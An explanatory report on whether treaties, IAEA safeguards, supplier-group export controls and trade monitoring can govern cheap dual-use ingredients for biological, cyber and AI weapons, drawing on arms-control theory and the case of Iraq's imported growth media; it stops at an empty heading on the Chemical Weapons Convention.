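# Can arms-control treaties and trade monitoring govern cheap, widely available ingredients for biological, cyber and AI weapons?

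## How treaties and trade controls are meant to stop weapons

Arms control is cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. This is roughly the definition most scholars would accept, according to *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025). Nonproliferation is the narrower aim of keeping a weapon or capability from spreading to more states or groups. Governments pursue both through treaties, which set out what states may not build, hold or hand over, and through trade controls, which let officials see who is buying what a weapon-maker would need and sometimes let them refuse the sale.

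It is an open question whether treaties and trade controls can govern the ingredients of biological, cyber and AI weapons, because many of those ingredients are inexpensive, in daily lawful use, or free to copy. Twentieth-century nuclear controls relied on scarcity. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either requires a large, specialised plant that few suppliers can equip. Inspectors can therefore monitor most of what matters by tracking the material. It is much less clear what they should track when no material is scarce.

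A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and weapons uses. Verification is how parties to a treaty check whether the others comply. A control list names goods, software or technology that a firm may export only with a licence. A supplier group is a set of exporting states that informally agree to keep common control lists. A chokepoint is a step in weapons production that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace.

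### The nuclear baseline

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and all parties may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states could have the bomb by the 1970s; today nine do. Daase and Kuhn credit the treaty for this. Some credit must go to the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked together to keep the number low, so we cannot tell from the record how well such a treaty would work without great-power support.

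Verification begins when a non-nuclear-weapon state signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. The design information covers each plant's layout, the quantity and form of its nuclear material, and how that material moves through the building. For a new plant, the state must provide the first design information as soon as it decides to build.

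Operators keep books for each section of a plant, recording what comes in, what goes out and what remains. At intervals they measure the stock and compare it with the books. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because some material clings to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure well. An agency needs a threshold for raising the alarm, because it would otherwise do so constantly over tiny discrepancies.

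That threshold is the "significant quantity". The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines it as the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kg of the isotope if the uranium is below 20 percent and would need further enrichment first.

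The agency also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from material still inside irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

These numbers make monitoring possible. Inspectors can measure whether 25 kg of uranium-235 has left a plant since their last visit, even though they can't measure whether a government wants a bomb. The conversion times determine how soon they must return. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

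The thresholds are still conventions. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the figure for the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Its workload is growing anyway, as C4ISRNET reported in October 2024 that the amount of material under safeguards had risen by 25 percent in a decade. So even in the case best suited to monitoring, cost helps determine how small a diversion inspectors try to catch.

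On site, inspectors count and identify fuel assemblies, sample loose material, check seals and review camera footage. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 locations. A state that wants to hide a diversion can take a little material at a time, falsify shipping records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the days of the inspection. Borrowing fails if inspectors visit both plants at once.

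Export licences cover what a state cannot make for itself. Under Article III of the NPT, parties may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), made up of 48 governments, applies this requirement to specific goods. It sets out its rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Its "Trigger List" covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Since 1992, the group's rules have allowed members to sell these to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards. A separate list covers dual-use items.

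A firm that wants to export applies to its own government. For Trigger List items, that government must obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government and be satisfied that the sale will not contribute to proliferation. The group does not make joint decisions on licences, but members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, and the others consult before approving a similar one, so a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another.

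Governments created many of these controls after failures. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device and showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be misused. In the early 1990s, governments learned that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought dual-use items that the group's guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover. The group adopted its dual-use list in 1992. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" rule, which provides a legal basis for stopping unlisted items that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear controls thus came to cover ordinary industrial goods. It helped that these goods had to end up in a few kinds of plant, and that the plants had to produce a material that inspectors could weigh.

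Accounting can detect missing material only if that material was recorded in the first place. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which gives the agency further legal powers in states that accept it. The agency's analysts map the plausible routes by which a given state could acquire one significant quantity. For example, a state could divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site, with a chance of being detected at each step.

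The system is weakest after detection, as Iran's case shows. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, which were part of a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. After Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency could no longer verify the country's stockpile. On 30 July it wrote to remind Iran that verification was overdue under the one-month goal. In November the Associated Press reported that the agency still could not establish the status of the stockpile, which it had last put at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At 60 percent enrichment, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In a later report, the IAEA (2026) said that restarting safeguards work in Iran was urgent and that its safeguards agreement could not be suspended under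 any circumstances.

Suppliers have a procedure for suspending nuclear transfers to a state that breaches its safeguards agreement, though each government decides for itself whether to use it. In Iran, accounting for nuclear material let governments know how much had gone unmonitored, and for how long, but it could not get the inspectors back in.

### The main instruments

Chemical weapons have a comparable set of institutions. Biological weapons and conventional dual-use goods have only parts of it.

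| Instrument | What it covers | Legally binding? | Who inspects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (191 parties) | Spread of nuclear weapons; safeguards on nuclear material | Yes | IAEA |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (48 governments) | Exports of nuclear and nuclear-related dual-use items | No; members apply its guidelines through national law | Nobody, but major sales require IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country |
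| Chemical Weapons Convention (193 parties) | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Yes | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons | Yes | Nobody |
| Australia Group (42 countries and the EU) | Exports of chemicals, biological agents and related dual-use equipment | No; each member licenses for itself | Nobody |
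| Wassenaar Arrangement (42 states) | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods and technology, including some software | No; a political commitment | Nobody |

*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) describes a trade-off between binding treaties and informal arrangements. Treaties provide enforcement and on-site inspection, but they take a long time to negotiate and are hard to change. Informal arrangements are quick and flexible, but they usually lack verification and states can easily drop them. Péczeli thinks many new military technologies cannot be counted or inspected at all, and would limit their most destabilising uses but not their development.

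Even weapons inspectors depend heavily on what states declare. The OPCW has overseen the destruction of every declared chemical stockpile, but in May 2026 its Director-General reported a significant discovery in Syria of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment left over from the former regime (Australia Group, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its parties are still discussing verification in a working group.

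The supplier groups have more influence than their legal status suggests. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes that group's lists as de facto international standards, and many governments outside the group use them in their own export laws. But each list covers specific items, so members must keep it current. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised the entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment that year, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

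Wassenaar decisions require consensus, as the WTO explains, and both Russia and Ukraine are members. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that the war between them had affected the work of all the main export control regimes, although they still made incremental updates to their lists. Such updates may be enough for goods that change slowly, but they are less likely to keep up with software.

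### Resolution 1540

Weapons treaties bind only the states that join them, so they place no direct obligations on terrorist groups. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) addresses that gap. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its decisions bind every member state, including those outside the weapons treaties. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring, moving or using them. States must also secure related materials at home and maintain border checks, export and trans-shipment controls, end-user checks, and penalties for violations.

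A Council committee gathers national reports under the resolution, which did not create an inspectorate. By March 2026, 185 states had filed a first report, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Filing a report is weak evidence that a state's controls work. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control laws, 22 years after the Council required effective controls from all states. The committee's expert group had only six of its nine posts filled in March, and Russia and the United States disagree over how closely the committee should direct it. Companies do some of the daily work. The logistics firm DHL, for example, told UN officials that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, US and EU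 sanctions lists.

The resolution's scope is also limited. Hacking tools and AI models are not among the weapons it covers, and a delivery system counts only if it is "specially designed" for nuclear, chemical or biological use. Hong Li of the OPCW told a UN side event in 2024 that inexpensive farm drones with tanks and sprayers "can be easily adjusted" to deliver chemical weapons, C4ISRNET reported. Because such drones are not designed for that purpose, the resolution's wording seems to cover them only where a treaty, a supplier group or a national control list already does.

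### Three meanings of "cheap and widely available"

An ingredient called cheap and widely available may have a low price, have many lawful users, or be free for anyone to copy. These properties cause problems at different points in the nuclear model.

When ingredients are cheap, a small group can buy what it needs without a state's budget, in purchases too small to stand out. Because the ingredients also have many lawful users, a purchase record is poor evidence of intent, and refusing a sale will usually hurt a laboratory or factory and seldom stop a weapon. Free copying of files undermines accounting because the owner still has the original, so nothing is missing from the books. Customs also has no parcel to inspect at the border.

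Synthetic DNA is cheap, at least in short pieces, and biology laboratories routinely order it for lawful work. The sequence that specifies the molecule is text that can be copied freely. But someone still has to build the molecule, and the firms that do so are a possible chokepoint.

Hacking code costs nothing to copy, but it can be expensive to develop because finding a new flaw can take rare skill. Security staff use much of the same code to test their own systems. Small commercial drones are inexpensive, and farmers, surveyors and film crews fly them. Factories have to build the drones, so there are shipments to monitor, but the software that steers them can spread as a file.

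Advanced AI chips are expensive and uncommon. Few firms can make them, which creates a chokepoint closer to the one for nuclear weapons than any that exists for DNA, code or drones. But as with ordinary goods, most buyers have lawful purposes.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are expensive to create but free to copy, because training a leading model takes large numbers of scarce chips. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can use the model without holding a copy, and the developer can cut them off. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and no authority can recall the copies. Export-control officials call the sending of files and know-how "intangible technology transfer", and Australia Group participants discussed controls on it in June 2026. A licence requirement can restrain a developer who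 has not yet sent the file, but it does little about the people who already have it.

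## Why common ingredients are harder to monitor

Almost every weapon shares technology with something civilian, yet states have limited warships, long-range missiles and nuclear material by treaty. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why DNA, hacking tools and small drones are so much harder to control. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe in *International Organization*, traces the difference to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which determines how much other information the monitoring would expose.

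An observer can more easily tell military from civilian uses if the military version looks different, comes from a different production process, or is found in recognisably military settings. It also helps if converting the civilian version takes a long time. Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had few of these advantages. They had to separate weapons machinery from general-purpose machinery in a country with some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work, as Vaynman and Volpe recount in their online appendix. The inspectors had to keep coming back unannounced, and Germany had to accept this because it had lost the war.

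In this theory, a technology is more integrated the more uses it has and the less each additional unit costs. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones. To check that a civilian factory is not secretly making them, inspectors would have to go inside, where they could also learn about commercial designs and the industrial base for every other military drone. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft.

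### Four combinations

Agreements should be easiest to reach when a technology has few uses and its military use is easy to tell apart from civilian use. Long-range rockets met both conditions by around 1970. In the 1964 talks on a missile freeze, the United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

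Nuclear technology also has few uses, but its military and civilian plants can be identical, so inspectors have to go inside. States accepted these inspections because they would reveal little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military fears. They also saw some benefit in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

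Warships are easier to monitor. Navies and shipyards keep many secrets, but heavy guns and armour are hard to miss. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped tonnage without inspections, and each power relied on its own intelligence services.

The remaining combination is technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle included in the ban. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about US military and civilian space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

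To test the theory more widely, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They split some technologies where the properties changed over time, giving 29 episodes in total. They wrote a case study of each episode, scored distinguishability as high or low, scored military and civilian integration separately, and compared the arms control record with the theory's prediction.

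| Military use easy to tell apart? | Range of uses | Episodes | Example | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 strong |
| No | Few | 6 | Nuclear technology | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Yes | Many | 16 | Warships | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| No | Many | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

"Neutral" means that something else may explain the outcome, such as a victor imposing terms on a defeated state. No episode contradicts the theory, but this is weaker support than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies and also judged whether each episode fit the theory. Also, only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of them is motor vehicles, which states never seriously tried to limit.

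Chemical and biological technology raise a more serious doubt. Since 1953 both have had the same scores: hard to distinguish, little military integration, a great deal of civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe group chemicals with nuclear technology and put biology in the dead zone. They argue that chemical firms were already subject to government inspections and had few secrets left to protect, while biotechnology firms had a lot to lose and fought inspections. This is plausible, but they had to study how the industries behaved in the negotiations to learn it. The scores alone would not have predicted that only the chemical treaty would have inspectors.

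The dataset also leaves out components and means of production, so applying the theory to weapon ingredients goes beyond what was tested. In a quick coding of some excluded items, semiconductors and high-performance computers were rated as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Such items were left out because states had little reason to limit them, and counting them would have overstated the support for the theory. Extending the theory to DNA or computer chips seems reasonable. But not every ingredient falls in the dead zone, since the nuclear episode is mostly about fissile material, which is also an ingredient.

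Vaynman and Volpe expect military uses of AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states should try to govern behaviour there rather than possession. They admit that states can then respond only after the damage is done.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Fear of cheating seems an obvious reason for states to refuse arms control, except that a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so often don't. They model one state that might arm and another that watches it. Secret arming does not pay if

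δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. G is what the cheat gains by being armed, compared with being caught and punished. S is the value a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The factor δ discounts payoffs that arrive a period later. The bracketed term is the chance that the cheat loses the reward because the watching state learns of the effort from monitoring or from the finished weapon.

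This sets a minimum for τ, which rises if arming becomes quicker or the military gain larger. Cheap ingredients lower k, which makes cheating more tempting, and they may also raise λ. On this reasoning, they need closer monitoring than expensive ones.

Monitoring can also reveal too much. The more inspectors see, the more the monitoring state may learn that would help it in a war, and beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum monitoring it requires is below that point. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough.

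In 1990s Iraq, inspections thorough enough to verify disarmament could also have threatened Saddam Hussein's security. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior US officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between verification and security, there would have been no war in 2003. That conclusion relies heavily on one factor, though captured recordings do show Saddam's officials discussing inspections as a threat to the regime.

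Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that avoid the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not itself accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty had narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

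The two articles share an author but disagree about why missile talks succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing differences between military and civilian rockets, citing the diverging boosters and launch sites described in a 1971 US intelligence estimate. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so the episode can't show which explanation is right. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors will do little to help monitor ingredients whose lawful and unlawful versions look the same.

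A broader ban can be easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the world wars could in theory have banned all mechanised vehicles, so that nobody had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The disruption to civilian life would probably have been far too great. A ban on all DNA synthesis would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on misuse, but it would be no more acceptable than the ban on vehicles.

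### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never leads to a false accusation. They note that a modest rate of false accusations would not change their results, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because states may be punished even if they comply. In trade monitoring of common goods, false accusations can easily outnumber correct ones.

Let p be the share of transactions that are unlawful, s the share of unlawful transactions that the monitoring system flags, and f the share of lawful transactions that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flag is right is

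sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose s is 99 percent, f is 1 percent, and ten shipments are unlawful.

| | Among 1,000 shipments | Among 1,000,000 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful shipments flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Lawful shipments flagged | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 50 percent | about 0.1 percent |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, and only the volume of lawful trade differs. In the smaller market, a flag gives officials good grounds to stop a shipment. In the larger one, about 999 of every 1,000 flagged shipments would be lawful. If each flag took one working day to resolve, clearing them all would occupy about 45 investigators for a year.

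Catching a larger share of unlawful shipments would barely help, since the system already catches nearly all of them. Among a million shipments, half of those flagged would be unlawful only if the false-alarm rate fell from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

Checking flagged shipments a second time can greatly improve accuracy if the second check's errors are unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, a second test would raise the chance that a flag is right to about 9 percent, and a third to about 91 percent. Real checks are seldom so independent. All three may flag a new laboratory, for example, because it has no trading history. The best additional check uses a different kind of information, as when firms that screen DNA orders look at the customer as well as the sequence. An intelligence tip can also help by directing officials to a small set of buyers among whom p is much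 higher.

Officials can also raise the threshold for an alarm and accept that they will miss more cases. The IAEA's significant quantity is such a compromise, but nuclear inspectors can measure a stock again when the records and measurements disagree. A customs officer checking a lawful-looking order for a common reagent has nothing comparable to measure.

### Substitution and small groups

All of this assumes the buyer orders something the system checks for. A buyer who switches to an unlisted input reduces s to zero for that purchase. The substitute may be a different starting chemical, a machine just below the listed specification, or a set of parts instead of the finished equipment.

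Chemistry offers many opportunities for substitution. Vaynman and Volpe cite an estimate that the industry makes well over 70,000 substances, many of them with multi-purpose equipment, and some common industrial chemicals are toxic enough to serve as weapons themselves. The drone market shifted toward systems outside export controls. In 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group for missiles, limited exports of drones with a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg. By 2012 its controls covered only 7 percent of drone systems.

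Governments can respond by listing the substitutes. This restores some detection, but if the substitutes are common, it also adds many lawful buyers, which lowers p and produces more false alarms. Catch-all rules like the nuclear suppliers' avoid an ever longer list, but they work only if somebody already has reason to suspect the buyer. In the nuclear case, inspectors can still track the plutonium or uranium, whatever equipment the buyer used. Substitutes can also take longer to use or work less well, so a control that forces buyers to use them may still slow a weapon down.

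Large actors leave more for monitors to find than small ones. State programmes need plants, staff and budgets, and an army that plans to use chemical weapons has to train special units and prepare delivery systems. Intelligence services can look for these things without examining a single purchase. Coe and Vaynman point out that making fissile material takes a few large plants and a long time, while turning it into a weapon is a small, quick job that a state could do at any of many military bases and pass off as conventional explosives testing. Detecting small, fast and dispersed activities requires much more intrusive inspections.

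Their argument concerns states, but a small group seems to be an extreme case of it. A few people working in one room might leave little trace beyond ordinary purchases. They have signed no treaty, so they have no deal to lose, and the inequality above doesn't describe their choice.

Secrecy limits monitoring much less when a government searches a building on its own territory, because the search doesn't expose its secrets to rivals. Many governments were inspecting their own chemical firms before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Most of the work against small groups therefore falls to police and domestic regulators, who have more access than international inspectors but still face false alarms.

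### Who decides what is adequate

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need some on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should live with, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

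Technical evidence narrowed the range of reasonable positions on the nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. But opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as grounds for rejecting the ban, while supporters stressed how hard this would be and the consequences of getting caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects similar disputes over limits on AI training. In *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) objects more generally to treating arms control as a technical exercise in stabilising deterrence, because this neglects political matters such as relations between the leading countries.

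The intermediate-range missile treaty supports her argument. The missiles were much the same in 1987 as in 1983. The inspection plan had changed, but political leaders in Moscow had also decided that their generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), her later book argues that the uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

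None of this refutes the theory of distinguishability and integration, which holds political conditions constant. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that politics may matter most where the technology poses few problems and much less in the dead zone, but leave that for others to test. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for their argument. The United States saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat, so the two governments agreed to a ban without inspections. The Soviets then broke the ban in ways that other states struggled to detect.

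## What controls on ordinary chemicals and laboratory supplies have achieved

Authorities have monitored bacterial growth media, industrial chemicals and cold medicine, sometimes with much more success than the false-alarm arithmetic would suggest. By that arithmetic, monitoring goods with many lawful buyers should rarely work. Monitoring worked where there were few buyers to watch, where the weapon needed large quantities, or where inspectors could compel access. In other cases it mostly delayed misuse rather than preventing it.

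### Iraq's growth media

Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, and a weapons programme can use it to grow anthrax. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. For four years Iraq told the commission that its biological programme had consisted of ten people doing basic research.

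In an April 1995 United Nations report, UNSCOM explained why it did not believe Iraq's claim that it had imported growth media for hospital laboratories. An Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988, but by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the purchases would have lasted nearly two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years.

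The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally buy packages of 0.1 to 1 kg because media spoil quickly once opened. The agency had bought only a few types, which suited anthrax and botulinum production and did not include the types hospitals use most.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the growth media still in storage. Iraq said that the other 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals, and that rioters destroyed all of it there after the war, along with the paperwork. But by Iraq's account, no media had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had resupplied the looted hospitals from the remaining stock. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. The health ministry had also kept placing its usual small orders, including kilograms of two media only months after the purchasing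 agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same products.

Inspectors got part of this evidence from a foreign supplier, which they identified from the original packaging. The supplier's data on types and quantities helped them press Iraq to disclose parts of its programme, according to *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM. Nobody had compared the trade records with hospital demand in 1988, when doing so might have stopped the programme. Inspectors made the comparison years later, after Iraq had produced the weapons.

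UNSCOM could not tell from the records what Iraq had grown. In its *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (June 1995), it argued that there was a high risk Iraq had used at least some of its supplies for weapons, because Iraq had obtained or sought everything it needed to make biological agents and could not account for it all. Iraq would not discuss the matter until it saw some prospect of relief from sanctions.

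On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two agents, but denied putting any into weapons. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) records that inspectors strongly suspected Iraq of adjusting the production figures in a draft declaration later that month to explain the missing growth media. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen many of the banned programmes, defected to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The growth media and Iraq's wish to end sanctions helped force the first admission, but the second probably owes more to Kamel's defection.

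Nobody fully accounted for the 17 tonnes of "lost" media. A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kg of it had gone into undeclared anthrax production, though this is one person's account. UNSCOM gave up on drawing up a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance (UNSCOM, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*, 1999).

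### What export licences had missed

More than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to UNMOVIC. Many did not know what their goods were for, and until the mid-1980s there were no international controls on dual-use chemical and biological exports.

The controls that followed left Iraq's chemical weapons programme short of precursors, the starting chemicals for its agents, and kept its biological programme from buying large fermenters abroad. Iraq responded by shifting orders to countries with weaker rules and hiring brokers who used false end-user certificates. It obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way, at higher cost.

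Iraq's biological weapons programme could also use equipment that civilian laboratories had already bought, over which export officials had no control. The exporting country refused a licence for a 5,000-litre fermenter that Iraq had contracted to buy, but Iraq had already moved nine smaller fermenters from a veterinary laboratory to Al Hakam, its main production site. By Iraq's account, Al Hakam made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

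### Resolution 1051

UN officials expected the Security Council to lift sanctions on Iraq eventually, and Iraq then to resume importing large amounts of dual-use equipment. In March 1996 the Council passed Resolution 1051, which approved a system for monitoring that trade. Like the later Resolution 1540, it was adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and bound all states. The resolution's text, *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (UN Security Council, 1996), also required the inspectors to keep commercial information confidential.

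Before a listed item was shipped, both Iraq and the supplier's government had to report the supplier, the item, the end user and the expected shipping date. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York gave each transaction a number and compared the two reports. Inspectors in Iraq could then tag the equipment on arrival and check that it was where Iraq said it would be.

This was a system of notification, and most items did not need the inspectors' approval. The rules, in UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995), dealt with several ways around it:

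- If goods changed destination to Iraq while in transit or in a warehouse, the country where they were had to report it.
- If Iraq imported more than its civilian needs justified, the inspectors could tell it to stop, then advise all states not to sign new contracts for the item.
- If inspectors found a listed item that Iraq had not reported, they would strongly presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and could have it disposed of.

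The last rule greatly reduced false alarms because inspectors in Iraq only had to check whether anyone had reported a fermenter, while a customs officer has to guess what the buyer intends to do with it. The system also covered only one country, whose government had recently run the programmes in question, so a discrepancy was far more likely to indicate prohibited activity than it would be in world trade as a whole.

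Trade monitoring in Iraq depended on inspectors who could go anywhere without notice. According to the rules, no other trade control included such inspection rights. In the autumn of 1995, UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Its biological team had made more than 150 inspections or visits in about six months, and 22 cameras covered three of the sites. This work covered only biological equipment, a small part of the total. UNMOVIC (2005) later counted about 7,900 known dual-use items at 109 sites, and only 130 of the items were biological.

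Inspectors found no evidence between 1996 and their departure in December 1998 that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports for banned weapons. They did find some listed goods that Iraq had not reported, which it said came from private traders on the "local market". While the inspectors were away, supplier governments kept sending reports but Iraq did not. Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies and used some of its imports to produce a missile that UNMOVIC ruled illegal in 2003. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq used chemical or biological imports from those years in weapons.

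UNMOVIC's later review, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, calls the import system very successful. The inspectors were judging their own work, though the change in Iraq's missile programme after they left gives that judgement some support. But UNSCOM reported in 1999 that some governments struggled to tell which items were on the list. It also thought that biological monitoring could be "at best a deterrent" at the sites it inspected. Import records are also of little use for goods a country makes itself. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to produce its own growth media, though the group had no direct evidence that Iraq used the product to grow anthrax.

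UNMOVIC doubted that other countries would accept inspectors with such powers. Iraq, like Germany in 1919, had to accept them because it had lost a war. Even then, the inspections worked only as long as the permanent members of the Security Council stayed reasonably united.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

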